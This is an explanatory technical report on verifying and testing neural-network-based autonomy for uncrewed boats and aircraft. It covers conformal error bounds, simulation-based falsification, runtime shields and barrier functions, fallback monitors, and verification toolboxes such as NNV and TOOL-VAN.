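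Watson and colleagues therefore made a separate table for each condition. A scenario is one condition lasting a fixed time, here 20 steps. They calculated an upper bound on the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. For an aircraft that very probably starts near the centreline and roughly parallel to it, the bound was 3.0% over two bright scenarios and 55.1% over two dark ones. It was 32.3% when darkness followed light and 36.8% when light followed darkness. A single table for all the images gave 30.7%, which is far too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

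An engineer often doesn't know in which order the conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues derived a rule for this case. It needs a set of starting situations, each described by the probabilities of the possible states, that meets two conditions:

- From every situation in the set, each scenario fails with a probability of at most ε.
- If the vehicle doesn't fail, it ends the scenario in a situation that is also in the set.

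Then k scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The second condition ensures that the vehicle never ends one scenario in a worse position than the calculation for the next one assumes. For bright scenarios alone, the researchers found a set with ε = 1%, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they used ε = 30.6%, which gives a limit of 52% over two scenarios and 97% over ten. These high limits mainly confirm that the aircraft shouldn't taxi in the dark with this network.

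Watson and colleagues also applied the rule to a simplified model of a small racing car, with straights, left turns and right turns as the scenarios. For any mixture of straights and right turns, ε was 13%, which gives a limit of 43% for four segments. A direct calculation for four right turns from a good starting position gave only 6.9%. The rule's limit is much higher because it also covers worse starting positions and any order of segments. Including left turns raised ε to 74%. They warn that their models are coarse and that readers should treat the absolute probabilities with caution.

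For a boat, the scenarios might be a minute of clear weather, a minute of rain and a minute of low sun. Someone would have to identify these conditions in advance and collect labelled images for each. The rule also assumes that conditions change abruptly, but dusk and fog usually develop gradually.

### Testing the model on new data

Watson and colleagues treat the counted error rates as exact, although a limited number of images gives only an estimate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* replaces each rate with a confidence interval. For example, if the network is correct on 90 of 100 images for one state, the 95% interval for its true accuracy in that state is 82.4% to 95.1%. The model checker then uses whichever rates within the intervals are worst for safety.

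An engineer can also use the intervals to test whether the model still applies in a new place, by collecting images there and calculating the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. If the network is correct on 45 of 50 images for the same state in a new harbour, and every error rate was equally likely beforehand, this probability is 87%. With 35 correct, it is about 1%, and the old safety result provides almost no information about the new harbour.

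The method repeats this for every state and reports the median probability. In a simulation of an agent moving towards a waypoint, the median was 65% to 78% for four sets of new data from unchanged conditions. It was 0 for ten sets with large added errors, in which the agent reached the waypoint in 2.5% to 50.5% of its runs. The test thus recognised severe changes, but the researchers left smaller ones out of the comparison because they could not clearly classify them as familiar or unfamiliar.

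The median is also a weak basis for a guarantee, because nearly half of the states may have a much lower probability. The paper's theorem applies to a stricter version that uses the lowest probability of any state. The researchers preferred the median because a few states with little data can make the lowest probability too small to be meaningful.

Covering every state takes a lot of data. The waypoint model has 576 cells, and the researchers collected 200 estimates for each, or 115,200 in total. Dividing each of a boat's six state variables into ten ranges would give a million cells. The paper names scalability as its main limitation and suggests using smaller cells only where they are needed.

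### When the recordings are no longer representative

A conformal guarantee holds on average over runs like those in the recordings. Suppose 4% of runs take place in fog, and the bound fails in all of them but in only 1% of the others. The overall failure rate is just under 5%, which satisfies a 5% guarantee, but the bound is useless in fog. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), researchers have shown that no method can give the same guarantee for each individual input if the data may follow any continuous distribution. The engineer can compute separate bounds for fog and clear weather, but a 5% failure rate requires at least 19 runs from each condition.

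The closed loop causes another problem because the controller influences which images the camera records. If the engineer computes an error bound from recorded runs and then changes the controller to pass the buoy at a greater distance, the buoy will look smaller in the images. The range estimates may then get worse, and the old bound may no longer hold. Geng, Waite and colleagues avoid this by recording all runs with one fixed controller, but an engineer who wants to use the bound to improve the controller can't do that.

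*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) proposes changing the controller in small steps. After each round of recordings, the method computes the error bound q for the current controller and adds a margin M for the effect of the next change:

new bound = q + M

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar procedure and calculates how much the errors can grow based on how sensitive the vehicle's path is to changes in the controller. Both methods require new recordings after each change, and the margin makes the controller more cautious. Both methods address errors in predicting how other road users or the vehicle itself will move, so engineers would have to adapt them to cameras. For a camera, the margin would depend on how quickly the estimates get worse as the view changes, which is hard to know without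 a model of the images.

If the engineer recorded every run in calm water, the 95% guarantee doesn't apply in a rough sea, even if the controller is unchanged. The most reliable remedy is to record new runs in the new conditions and recompute the bound, which doesn't require retraining the network. In the Mountain Car test, Geng, Waite and colleagues used blurred images to compute bounds for a network trained on sharp ones, and the bounds held on blurred test images at about the intended rate. For a boat, extending the guarantee to rough water means recording runs there with a second, accurate navigation system to measure the errors.

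If the recordings include some rough water, the engineer can give those runs more weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover weighted versions of conformal prediction. Suppose 10% of the recorded runs took place in rough water, but the next mission will have 50%. Each rough run then gets a weight of 5 and each calm run a weight of about 0.56. The bound now depends heavily on a few rough runs, so it is less certain. The method also assumes that the rough water on the mission resembles that in the recordings.

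The engineer can also reserve part of the permitted failure rate for unfamiliar conditions. Suppose up to 4% of future runs may be unlike anything in the recordings, and the engineer counts all of them as failures. To keep the total failure rate at 5%, the bound may fail in only about 1% of familiar runs. With 99 recordings, the bound is then the largest recorded error instead of the 95th smallest. The boat can stop relying on the bound when an alarm detects unfamiliar images, but if more than 5% of runs may be unfamiliar, no bound computed from these recordings can support a 95% guarantee.

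## Finding failures in simulation and stopping them in operation

A boat's complete autonomy system is usually too large for the proofs described so far, because it combines an object detector with millions of parameters, a route planner, ordinary control code and several sensors. Engineers can still run the software in a simulator and search for conditions in which it fails. They can also add safeguards that keep the boat safe when a network makes a mistake.

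### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification treats the simulator as a function that turns a starting state x₀ and an input signal u, such as wind or another vessel's movements, into a run. As *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains, the task is to find an x₀ and a permitted u whose run breaks the requirement. Search programs usually minimise a robustness score ρ, the margin that temporal logic assigns to each run:

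minimise ρ(run from x₀ with u)

A negative score means the run failed. Suppose the boat must stay at least 100 metres from a crossing vessel, so the score is the smallest distance between them minus 100. In the first run they pass 340 metres apart, which gives +240. When the search raises the other vessel's speed from 5 to 6 metres per second, the score drops to +80. Adding rain brings it to −10, a failure. If each run returned only "pass" or "fail", the first two results would be identical and would not show that the higher speed had brought the boat closer to failure.

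Wind can vary at every instant, so the search needs a way to describe it with few numbers. An engineer might have the search set the wind speed every 10 seconds for a minute, which takes seven numbers, and connect these values with straight lines. This keeps the search manageable but excludes gusts that last only 3 seconds.

When a requirement has several parts, joining two of them with "and" gives the smaller of their scores, and joining them with "or" gives the larger. "Always" gives the smallest score over time, and "at some time" gives the largest. The combined score can change abruptly, and a complicated simulator rarely provides the score's slope. Search programs therefore tend to use methods that need only the scores, such as genetic algorithms or simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse run to avoid getting stuck.

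The units also affect the combined score. If the boat must stay 100 metres from other vessels and never heel more than 20 degrees, margins of 30 metres and 5 degrees give a combined score of 5. The search then concentrates on the heel angle, although 5 degrees isn't obviously a narrower margin than 30 metres. Dividing each margin by a typical value reduces the problem, but someone has to choose those values.

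A run can also score well without testing a rule. For example, a run with no crossing vessel satisfies "if a vessel crosses from starboard, give way". *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, which uses the failures it finds to train ship controllers, therefore also reports how many encounters tested the rules.

### Scenic, the Berkeley VerifAI toolkit and adaptive stress testing

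Someone has to tell the search which situations to consider. Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a whole family of scenes in a few lines. Here is one for the crossing encounter, using a Boat class that the engineer has defined for the simulator:

```
param rain = Range(0, 10)
ego = new Boat at (0, 0), facing 0 deg
other = new Boat at (Range(50, 400), Range(50, 900)),
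    facing Range(60, 120) deg
require (distance from ego to other) > 150
```

The boat under test, `ego`, points north. The other vessel starts 50 to 400 metres to the east and 50 to 900 metres to the north. Scenic measures headings anticlockwise from north, so a heading of 60 to 120 degrees points the other vessel roughly west, across the boat's path. The last line discards scenes where the two start too close together.

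By itself, Scenic draws these numbers at random. The Berkeley VerifAI toolkit adds the search. It picks the numbers, runs the simulator, scores the run and uses the score to pick the next numbers. To let the search control a number, engineers replace `Range` with `VerifaiRange`. The toolkit also records the failures in a table, where engineers can look for common causes. Its developers tried it on an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft using a neural network. They found conditions in which the aircraft left the runway, traced several causes and used the results to retrain the network.

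Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most likely run that ends in failure, whereas a search for the lowest score tends to find very unlikely conditions. At each step, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error. It receives a higher reward for likelier disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends safely.

For example, suppose gusts follow a bell curve and the boat hits a pontoon if the gusts over four steps add up to 4 standard deviations. One gust of 4 standard deviations followed by three calm steps would cause a collision, and so would four gusts of 1 standard deviation each. The second sequence is about 400 times as likely, so it is more useful to report. This ranking assumes that gusts are independent, which real gusts often aren't.

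### Using proofs to narrow the search

In the braking-car study described earlier, the researchers ran simulations first and tried to prove the remaining cases safe. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) reverses the order and uses reachability to discard safe cases before the search begins.

Their method concerns control code with branches. One of their test systems is a water tank whose level must not exceed 8 for 30 seconds. Its code has four branches, depending on the level. If the code ran once a second, there would be 4³⁰ possible sequences of branches, or about a billion billion. RampoNN handles them in groups:

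1. Compute the range of commands that each branch can produce. Between levels 5 and 7, for example, the tank's inflow is (7 − level)/2, so it lies between 0 and 1.
2. Arrange the sequences of branches in a tree, in which each path from the root is the beginning of many sequences.
3. For each path, bound the robustness score of every run that starts that way. One network predicts the physical state, and a second computes the score.
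4. If the lowest possible score is above zero, discard the path and everything that follows from it. If the highest is below zero, mark the path as unsafe. Otherwise, extend it by one step and repeat.
5. Run an ordinary falsification program on the sequences that remain.

Step 4 discards little unless the bounds are tight. For the smallest ReLU network that Tsujio and colleagues tried on the tank, the computed set of states was more than four times as large as the set found by random sampling. They replaced the ReLUs with a kind of polynomial that is easier to bound. They report finding failures up to 98.27% faster, by which they presumably mean that it took that much less time.

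RampoNN assumes an upper limit on the error of the network that predicts the physical state, and enlarges the set of states by that amount at every step. If the actual error exceeds this limit, the discarded cases may be unsafe. In the remaining cases, the failures that the falsification program reports are real, but it can miss others. Tsujio and colleagues tested the method on the tank and a car engine. A boat's control code also has branches, such as following a route or avoiding a collision, but a neural network controller might not split into a few branches with narrow command ranges.

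### Simulation tests for ships

For years, researchers tested ship navigation algorithms in very few situations. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 86 relied only on simulations of 1 to 12 scenarios, 3 used a real or model boat, and 43 reported no verification or validation. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, which describes a prototype test system, argues that safe deployment requires large-scale simulation as well as trials at sea.

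*Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* generates scenarios with Sobol sequences, which fill a space more evenly than random numbers, and then uses fixed rules to pick out the hazardous cases. This method doesn't account for where the system under test is weak. Porres and colleagues instead train a neural network during testing to predict which scenarios will be difficult. In a trial with 6,000 scenarios and a collision-avoidance network, most of the selected scenarios were challenging.

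*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of an untested case from tested cases nearby and gives the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose the score is a margin in metres, and the model estimates 12 metres for one starting position, with a standard deviation of 3, and 20 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 9. Three standard deviations below the estimate, the margin is 3 metres in the first case and −7 metres in the second, so the second case is the better one to simulate next, despite its higher estimate.

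The method stops when it finds a failure or when the whole range of cases is safe at the chosen confidence level. Torben and colleagues applied it to a collision-avoidance system for a small, fast vessel, which was required to keep a safe distance, complete the mission and follow the COLREGs. They report that the method covered the range in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by brute force.

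The confidence depends on similar cases having similar scores, which is doubtful near a decision boundary. The boat may turn to starboard for a vessel 5 degrees off the bow but hold its course for one at 6 degrees, so the margin can jump between neighbouring cases.

A search can vary only the conditions the simulator models. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) adds weather and water depth to a simulator from Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping. The user sets rain, fog and sea state on scales from 0 to 10, with a rain setting of 10 equal to 100 millimetres per hour. These three settings would be natural inputs for a falsification program.

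Rain and fog weaken the radar echo, and a weaker echo makes the measured distance less accurate. The simulator computes the standard deviation of the distance error as

σ = c / (2B·√(2·SNR))

where c is the speed of light, B is the receiver's bandwidth and SNR is the strength of the echo relative to the noise. If heavy rain costs the echo 6 decibels, its strength falls to a quarter and the error doubles. Distance has a larger effect. In clear air, a target twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the echo, which makes the error four times as large.

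Patil and colleagues imported seabed surveys of the ports of Houston and Los Angeles to model water depth. The planner treats water shallower than the vessel's draught plus a safety margin as a fixed obstacle. This allows tests in which a turn that avoids another ship would run the vessel aground.

They report that weather and other environmental conditions substantially affected the vessel's behaviour in their simulations. However, the radar model produces a list of detected objects with random errors added, not a radar image, so it can't be used to test a network that takes radar images as input. It also leaves out false echoes from wave crests, which can hide a small boat.

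Companies are now testing commercial systems on larger sets of scenarios. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reported that Robosys had tested its navigation software at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, on 55 benchmark traffic scenarios from the classification society DNV. These covered head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more vessels. Further tests included fishing vessels, navigation near the shore and dense traffic based on ships' position broadcasts.

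The article reads as the vendor's own account. It says that MARIN obtained performance scores but doesn't give them or say whether the software failed any scenario. Despite the headline, it also says that MARIN's testbed will be able to validate such systems "once mature". The article is therefore evidence that the tests took place, but not of how safe the software is.

### When the search finds nothing

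The statistical bound from 300 successful runs doesn't apply to a directed search, which chooses each run based on earlier results rather than at random. A search that finds no failure shows only that this program, with this budget, found none among the conditions it could vary.

Even thousands of simulation runs cover few of the possible scenarios when many conditions vary. If five numbers describe a scenario, 6,000 runs are enough to test every combination of five values for each number, but not six. With ten numbers, they are enough for only two values each.

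Engineers can test a search by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. For example, they could make the boat's software ignore vessels on bearings between 30 and 32 degrees. If the search misses nine out of ten such faults, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. Engineers can also reserve some simulation runs for random sampling, which, unlike the search, supports a statistical bound on the failure rate in the simulator.

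A failure in simulation is much stronger evidence, but an error in the simulator may still have caused it. The engineer should check whether the boat could physically follow the simulated path and whether a real sensor would give the simulated readings. If it is safe, the best check is to repeat the run on the water with a virtual vessel in place of the other boat.

### Shields and barrier functions

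Some failures will remain after any search, so engineers can add a shield, a small program that checks each command before it reaches the rudder or engine. In the cross-track example, a network chooses a sideways speed u twice a second, and wind and current push the boat by at most 0.2 metres per step:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u + w

To keep the boat within 1 metre of its track, the shield allows a command only if x + 0.5u lies between −0.8 and 0.8. Suppose the boat is 0.9 metres to the right (x = 0.9) and the network commands 0.4 metres per second to the right (u = 0.4). Then x + 0.5u would be 1.1, so the shield replaces the command with the nearest safe one, 0.2 metres per second to the left. The network can be any size because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

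The engineer still has to prove that the shield always has a safe command to choose. At the right-hand edge of the corridor, the boat must move left at 0.4 metres per second or more. If it can manage only 0.3, the shield has no safe command there. The shield also relies on an estimate of the boat's position. If that estimate may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the shield has to keep the estimated x plus 0.5u between −0.3 and 0.3, which requires a faster response. If this error limit holds with 95% probability, the guarantee also holds with 95% probability.

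Barrier functions extend this idea to continuous motion. A function h(x) is positive or zero in the states the engineer considers safe and negative elsewhere. It is a valid barrier function if, for every state with h(x) ≥ 0, the vehicle has an available command u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. The closer the vehicle gets to the boundary, the more slowly the condition lets it approach, and at the boundary h can't fall. In each cycle, the software finds the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the network's command. This is usually a small calculation if the command enters the equations of motion linearly.

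Finding h is the hard part. For a boat heading straight for a buoy at distance D and speed v, an obvious choice is h = D − 10. With α = 0.2, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.2(D − 10), which allows 8 metres per second at a distance of 50 metres. At that point, the boat would have to slow down at 1.6 metres per second squared to stay within the limit. If it can slow down at only 1 metre per second squared, no command satisfies the condition, and h isn't a valid barrier function.

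Including the stopping distance solves this:

h = D − 10 − v²/2

At full braking, D and v²/2 fall at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds. At 8 metres per second, the boat must now start braking at least 42 metres from the buoy. If it takes 2 seconds to respond, it needs another 16 metres, or 58 in all.

### Switching to a simpler controller in time

Another safeguard is a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify, such as one that stops the boat. The network steers while conditions are good, and a monitor switches to the fallback when they aren't. The engineer has to prove that there is a set of states from which the fallback always keeps the boat safe, and that the monitor will switch while the boat is still in that set, no matter what the network commands before then.

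For the boat in the last example, the first set contains distances of at least 58 metres at 8 metres per second. Suppose this is its top speed, the monitor runs five times a second and switching takes 0.3 seconds. The boat can then travel 4 metres between crossing a limit and the start of the fallback, so the monitor has to switch at 62 metres. A detector with a range of 80 metres leaves 18 metres to spare, enough for about 11 missed images in a row.

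The fallback also needs reliable information. If it uses the same camera as the network, spray on the lens will disable both. Radar or a chart with satellite positioning would be a better source, though neither is error-free.

Stopping is less clearly safe at sea than on a road. A boat with its engine off in a current of 0.5 metres per second drifts 10 metres in 20 seconds, so the proof has to include holding position or moving to open water. Stopping can also break the COLREGs when the boat is supposed to keep its course and speed so that another vessel can avoid it. The engineer also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If the monitor hands it back as soon as the boat is barely safe, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds, and separate proofs for each controller don't cover this switching.

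Monitors can also check traffic rules, but the exact positions and future actions of other vessels are unknown. Dietrich and colleagues designed a method to compute, in real time, lower and upper limits on the margin by which a boat satisfies a rule. The boat complies if the lower limit is positive and breaks the rule if the upper limit is negative. For example, if the distance to another vessel will be between 85 and 130 metres and the rule requires at least 100, the margin lies between −15 and +30 metres. The result is then undecided, and a monitor designed to be cautious would raise an alarm.

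The limits are quick to compute for rules that depend on a single quantity, such as the angle between two vessels. For collision risk over a period of time, Dietrich and colleagues use a conservative quadratic function.

### Alarms for unfamiliar images

A range estimate does not show whether the image behind it was unlike the training images. One kind of alarm compares the network's internal values for the new image with those for the training images. Another compresses and reconstructs the image with an autoencoder, which tends to reconstruct unfamiliar scenes poorly. A third runs several separately trained networks and checks for disagreement between their outputs.

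Each method computes a number for every image and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold set by the engineer. If 1% of ordinary images exceed the threshold, a camera that records five images a second will cause a false alarm about every 20 seconds. The engineer could require ten alarms in a row before switching to the fallback. The boat covers 16 metres in the 2 seconds this takes, so the fallback needs 78 metres instead of 62. That leaves the detector with a range of 80 metres only 2 metres to spare.

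Engineers can estimate the rate of false alarms from recordings of ordinary images alone, but the rate of missed alarms is much harder to estimate because it depends on scenes that nobody has recorded. For example, testing the alarm on fog, glare and ice doesn't show that it would react to foam from a burst pipe. These alarms are therefore useful alongside a barrier function or a second sensor, but are a poor substitute for either.

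### Experiments with a small uncrewed boat

Mahesh, Paine and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, tested some of these ideas on the water. They ran more than 80 missions on the Charles River near MIT in 2023 with a Clearpath Heron, a small catamaran with two thrusters. The published results come from the last day, when winds were between 2.2 and 4.9 metres per second.

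The boat's adaptive controller contains a model of how the boat should respond. When the real boat responds differently, for instance because a thruster has lost power, the controller adjusts a correction to its commands until the boat's response matches the model. Mahesh and colleagues compared this controller with the boat's standard one, in use for about seven years, and with a modern one without the adaptive correction.

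The missions included three kinds of deliberate disturbance: software halved the left thruster's output, a sail caught the wind on one side, and a five-gallon bucket dropped into the water and dragged behind the boat. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) position error in metres.

| Disturbance | Standard controller | Modern, not adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, waves and current only | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
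| Left thruster at half power | 2.54 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Bucket dragging behind | 1.89 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Sail | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The adaptive controller reduced the error by 45% to 81% compared with the standard controller. But most of the gain came from the modern design rather than the adaptation, and the adaptive version was slightly worse with the faulty thruster.

Ten times a second, a separate program compared the boat's recent movements with the model's predictions and treated the difference as a disturbance with an average and a spread. It then used bound propagation to compute reachable sets, which cover where the boat could go next, and checked whether any touched an unsafe area. Because the disturbance is estimated during the mission, the program doesn't have to assume the worst storm at all times. In the cross-track example, the final radius is 0.1 + 2w metres, where w is the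 disturbance in metres per step. A worst-case w of 0.5 gives a radius of 1.1 metres, while an estimate of 0.1 on a calm day gives 0.3 metres.

The proof that the sets contain the boat's future positions assumes that the estimates are accurate, that the disturbance stays within a chosen number of standard deviations, such as three, and that the disturbance changes only gradually. A rope around the propeller violates the last assumption. The sets computed just before such a fault don't cover what happens next, and the program can correct them only after it observes the effect.

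Mahesh and colleagues then set up two harder tasks. In the first, the boat had to pass through a virtual canal 8 metres wide, where software simulated how a ship swings off line near a bank. Halfway along, the sail opened and the left thruster lost half its power. The boat got through with the adaptive controller but hit the virtual bank with the standard one. After the sail opened, the reachable sets shrank and extended less far ahead of the boat, then partly recovered as the controller adapted.

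In the second task, one boat had to hold its position beside another, as ships do when transferring supplies under way. Software imitated the force that draws two hulls together. This force alone triggered the emergency collision avoidance with the standard controllers, but the boats with adaptive controllers completed the task even with a thruster fault on each and the bucket behind one of them. Each controller tested had only one trial per task, and the non-adaptive modern controller, which had done nearly as well in the earlier tests, was not tested in either task.

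These experiments come closer to real marine conditions than most work on reachable sets, but they don't include the neural networks that make verification difficult. The boat found its position with satellite navigation and inertial sensors, not a camera, and its controller was not a deep network. To save time, the reachability program modelled only the boat's line-following behaviour and left out collision avoidance. The program could warn a supervisor that the boat might leave the safe area, but it didn't hand control to a fallback.

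## Building the methods into a toolbox for engineers

Most of the methods described so far exist as separate pieces of research software, each with its own settings and input format. To check one boat, an engineer might need a verifier for the detector, a reachability tool for the steering network and a simulator with a search program. A toolbox puts such programs behind one interface, so the engineer describes the network and the requirement only once. The Navy requested a product of this kind in 2023, and several toolboxes now do part of what it asked for.

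### From the network file to the report

Suppose a convolutional network steers a boat by taking a greyscale camera image and outputting a rudder command y, from −1 (full port) to +1 (full starboard). An engineer has a photograph of a vessel close on the starboard bow and wants to know whether haze could make the network command a turn to port.

The toolbox first imports the network file and rebuilds the network in its own form. The toolbox NNV has code for 48 types of layer, according to its *Supported Architectures & Layers*, and one of these is a placeholder for layers it can't import. A tool that treated such a layer as if it did nothing would verify a different network, so the import step should list every substitution. It should also run a few hundred photographs through the original network and the imported copy and compare the commands they output. This would reveal common mistakes,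 such as giving brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 to a network that takes 0 to 1.

In the requirement editor, the engineer picks the photograph, selects haze, lets the transmission t vary from 0.4 to 1, and requires y ≥ 0. The transmission is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, and it is the only unknown. The editor then writes the query, including the negated requirement y < 0. It should also display the photograph at a few values of t, because an engineer can judge a hazy picture more easily than a formula.

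The next step is to choose a method. A tool can largely automate this choice using the number of unknowns, the size and layers of the network, and whether the engineer has supplied equations of motion.

| Job | Method to try | What success provides |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few unknowns, such as haze or brightness | Bound propagation, splitting the ranges of the unknowns | Proof |
| Thousands of pixels that vary independently | Bound propagation, splitting on the network's units | Proof |
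| Small controller with equations of motion | Reachability analysis | Proof for the modelled vehicle over a limited time |
| Network too large to bound | Conformal prediction from samples | Statistical bound |
| Complete system in a simulator | Falsification | Counterexamples, but no guarantee if there are none |

For the haze job, the tool should first run the network at perhaps 200 values of t, which takes little time and may already reveal a failure. Since t is the only unknown, the tool then puts the haze formula in front of the network as an extra layer and splits the range of t. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV followed a similar order in the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, searching for counterexamples first and using its exact method last.

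Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present the latest version of the toolbox in *NNV3* and give evidence for leaving the exact method until last. They ran 20 queries on Property 3 of the aircraft system ACAS Xu, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The approximate method proved 10 and took 0.7 seconds per query on average. The exact method proved only 8, because it ran out of time on 9.

If the solver finds a failure, such as y = −0.05 at t = 0.41, the counterexample viewer should show the hazy image beside the original, with the rudder command in degrees. It should also run the hazy image through the boat's own software, since the failure may not occur there. A slider for t would let the engineer see the value at which the turn to port begins.

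Finally, the report should contain everything another engineer needs to repeat the check: the exact network file, the photograph, the haze formula and its limits, the software versions and the settings. It should also state that the result applies to one photograph and one command, and does not show whether the boat avoids the other vessel.

### When the answer is "unknown"

Suppose the 200 test runs find no turn to port, and the solver proves that y ≥ 0 for t from 0.43 to 1. Between 0.40 and 0.43, however, its lower bound on y is still −0.03 when the time runs out. The result for the whole requirement is "unknown", but that word alone hides most of what the engineer needs. A better message would be:

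The toolbox proved the property for this photograph when at least 43% of the scene's light reaches the camera. The range from 40% to 43% was still undecided when the run reached its 10-minute time limit. The lowest command in 200 tests was +0.02, and the computed lower limit was −0.03.

The lowest possible command lies between −0.03 and +0.02, a gap narrow enough that splitting the remaining range further might settle the question. If the computed limit were −0.8, the bounds would be very loose, and the engineer should probably try another method or retrain the network to make it easier to verify. A third option is to claim the guarantee only for t ≥ 0.43 and switch to a fallback controller in thicker haze, which requires a reliable way to measure haze.

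Some unknown results have causes other than loose bounds. The tool may have run out of memory, or the network may contain a layer that the solver doesn't support, in which case more time won't help. The message should name the cause. It also shouldn't suggest that "unknown" means "probably safe", because the solver may have failed to find a real counterexample.

A toolbox that gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof has to label the result clearly. NNV 3.0 can use conformal prediction when a network is too large for it to bound. Tumlin and colleagues tried this on three properties of the cut-down YOLO detector from the competition, using 9,230 samples for each, and the calculations took 111 to 132 seconds. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way produce outputs inside the computed set. But the tool reports the result as "UNSAT", the same word it uses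 for a proof. The paper explains the difference, but an engineer who sees only the results could easily miss it. A toolbox with several solvers could have attempted a proof first, since alpha-beta-CROWN proved most of the detector's properties in 2026.

### Four existing toolboxes

NNV is an open-source toolbox from Vanderbilt University, but it runs in MATLAB, which is commercial software. CORA also needs MATLAB, while StarV runs in Python. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, sells its own verification library and added an interface to alpha-beta-CROWN in 2026.

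| Toolbox | Networks | Closed loop | Runs in | Results in the 2026 competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV 3.0 | Widest range, including segmentation, graph and video networks | Linear plants, and nonlinear ones through CORA | MATLAB | 5th of 13 for single networks; no closed-loop entry |
| StarV | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, segmentation | Linear plants | Python | None |
| CORA | Fully connected, convolutional, graph | Linear and nonlinear plants | MATLAB | 6th of 13 for single networks; proved 14 of 23 closed-loop cases |
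| MathWorks library | Those that its own methods or alpha-beta-CROWN can handle | None | MATLAB | None of its own; alpha-beta-CROWN came 1st |

The coverage information for the first three comes mainly from NNV's developers, who chose the categories in their comparison of 14 tools. NNV's documentation lists vision transformers among the supported networks, but Tumlin and colleagues write that NNV 3.0 doesn't yet handle attention, which transformers need. An engineer should try to import the actual network before relying on such a list to choose a toolbox.

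NNV's wide coverage also doesn't mean it can settle large problems. Tumlin and colleagues describe their tests as demonstrations of feasibility. For example, they tested its video analysis on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits. NNV proved for seven clips that small changes to the pixels don't change the label, and left the other three undecided.

They also compared NNV with the MathWorks library. On the 20 queries for Property 3, NNV's approximate method proved 10. The library proved none because it offered only interval bounds for this kind of requirement, and these were too loose. On convolutional networks that predict when aircraft equipment will need maintenance, each tool proved 10 of 62 queries and found 47 counterexamples. On another set of 30 image queries, neither proved any.

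This comparison used the 2025 version of the MathWorks library, but the 2026 version lets users call alpha-beta-CROWN, which settles all the competition's ACAS Xu queries. The library with this interface now looks like the strongest of the four for questions about a single network. For a steering network with nonlinear equations of motion, the evidence for CORA is better than for the others. None of the four covers the boat's whole problem, which combines a large camera network, waves and a slow hull.

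### Two products of the Navy's request

Charles River Analytics' *TOOL-VAN* describes the Toolbox for Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Components (TOOL-VAN), which the company is developing for the Navy. The company's *Building confidence in autonomous systems through better verification* reports a second-phase award of up to $2 million from the Office of Naval Research.

According to the company, users work by drag and drop, and the software chooses a verification method from its library. It then produces a report that predicts the network's behaviour in a range of scenarios. The company says the analysis covers changes in contrast, lighting and weather. The second phase is meant to add more formal methods and improve the interface.

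These are company claims without measurements. Charles River Analytics doesn't name the algorithms or give the size of the networks, the running times or the share of queries that end in "unknown". It also doesn't say whether the software represents weather with a formula or a learned model, which affects the strength of the guarantee. A report that "predicts" behaviour might contain proofs, statistical estimates or test results.

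The company also says that most other approaches can't analyse environmental factors because they can evaluate only a finite number of test cases. This is true of ordinary testing, but DeepCert could already prove properties for continuous ranges of haze in 2021. TOOL-VAN would be a real advance if it made such methods usable by non-specialists, but the published descriptions aren't enough to judge whether it does.

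OptoXense, a small company in California, received $139,974 for a first phase that ran from July 2023 to January 2024. Inknowvation's *Verification Tool for Intelligent Autonomous Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence Components* reproduces the summary of its proposal. The company worked with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and named five obstacles:

- Existing methods are too slow, too conservative and too demanding of memory for large problems.
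- Users need quantitative results in real time.
- They also need an intuitive interface that works with ROS, a widely used set of software for robots.
- The tools have to handle requirements over time.
- One tool should cover all these needs, because engineers can't be expected to learn a separate interface for each method.

These largely match the Navy's complaints. The plan was to build on NNV, remove its dependence on proprietary software and release the result as open source. The university's lead researcher, named as Dr Tran, had been developing NNV. Inknowvation's award record, last edited in April 2024, lists no second phase. Tran's work on StarV has similar aims, but it isn't clear whether any of it came from this award.

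NNV's team at Vanderbilt has since written n2v, an open-source successor in Python that doesn't need MATLAB. It came 8th in the 2026 competition and settled 1,677 queries, fewer than NNV's 1,991.

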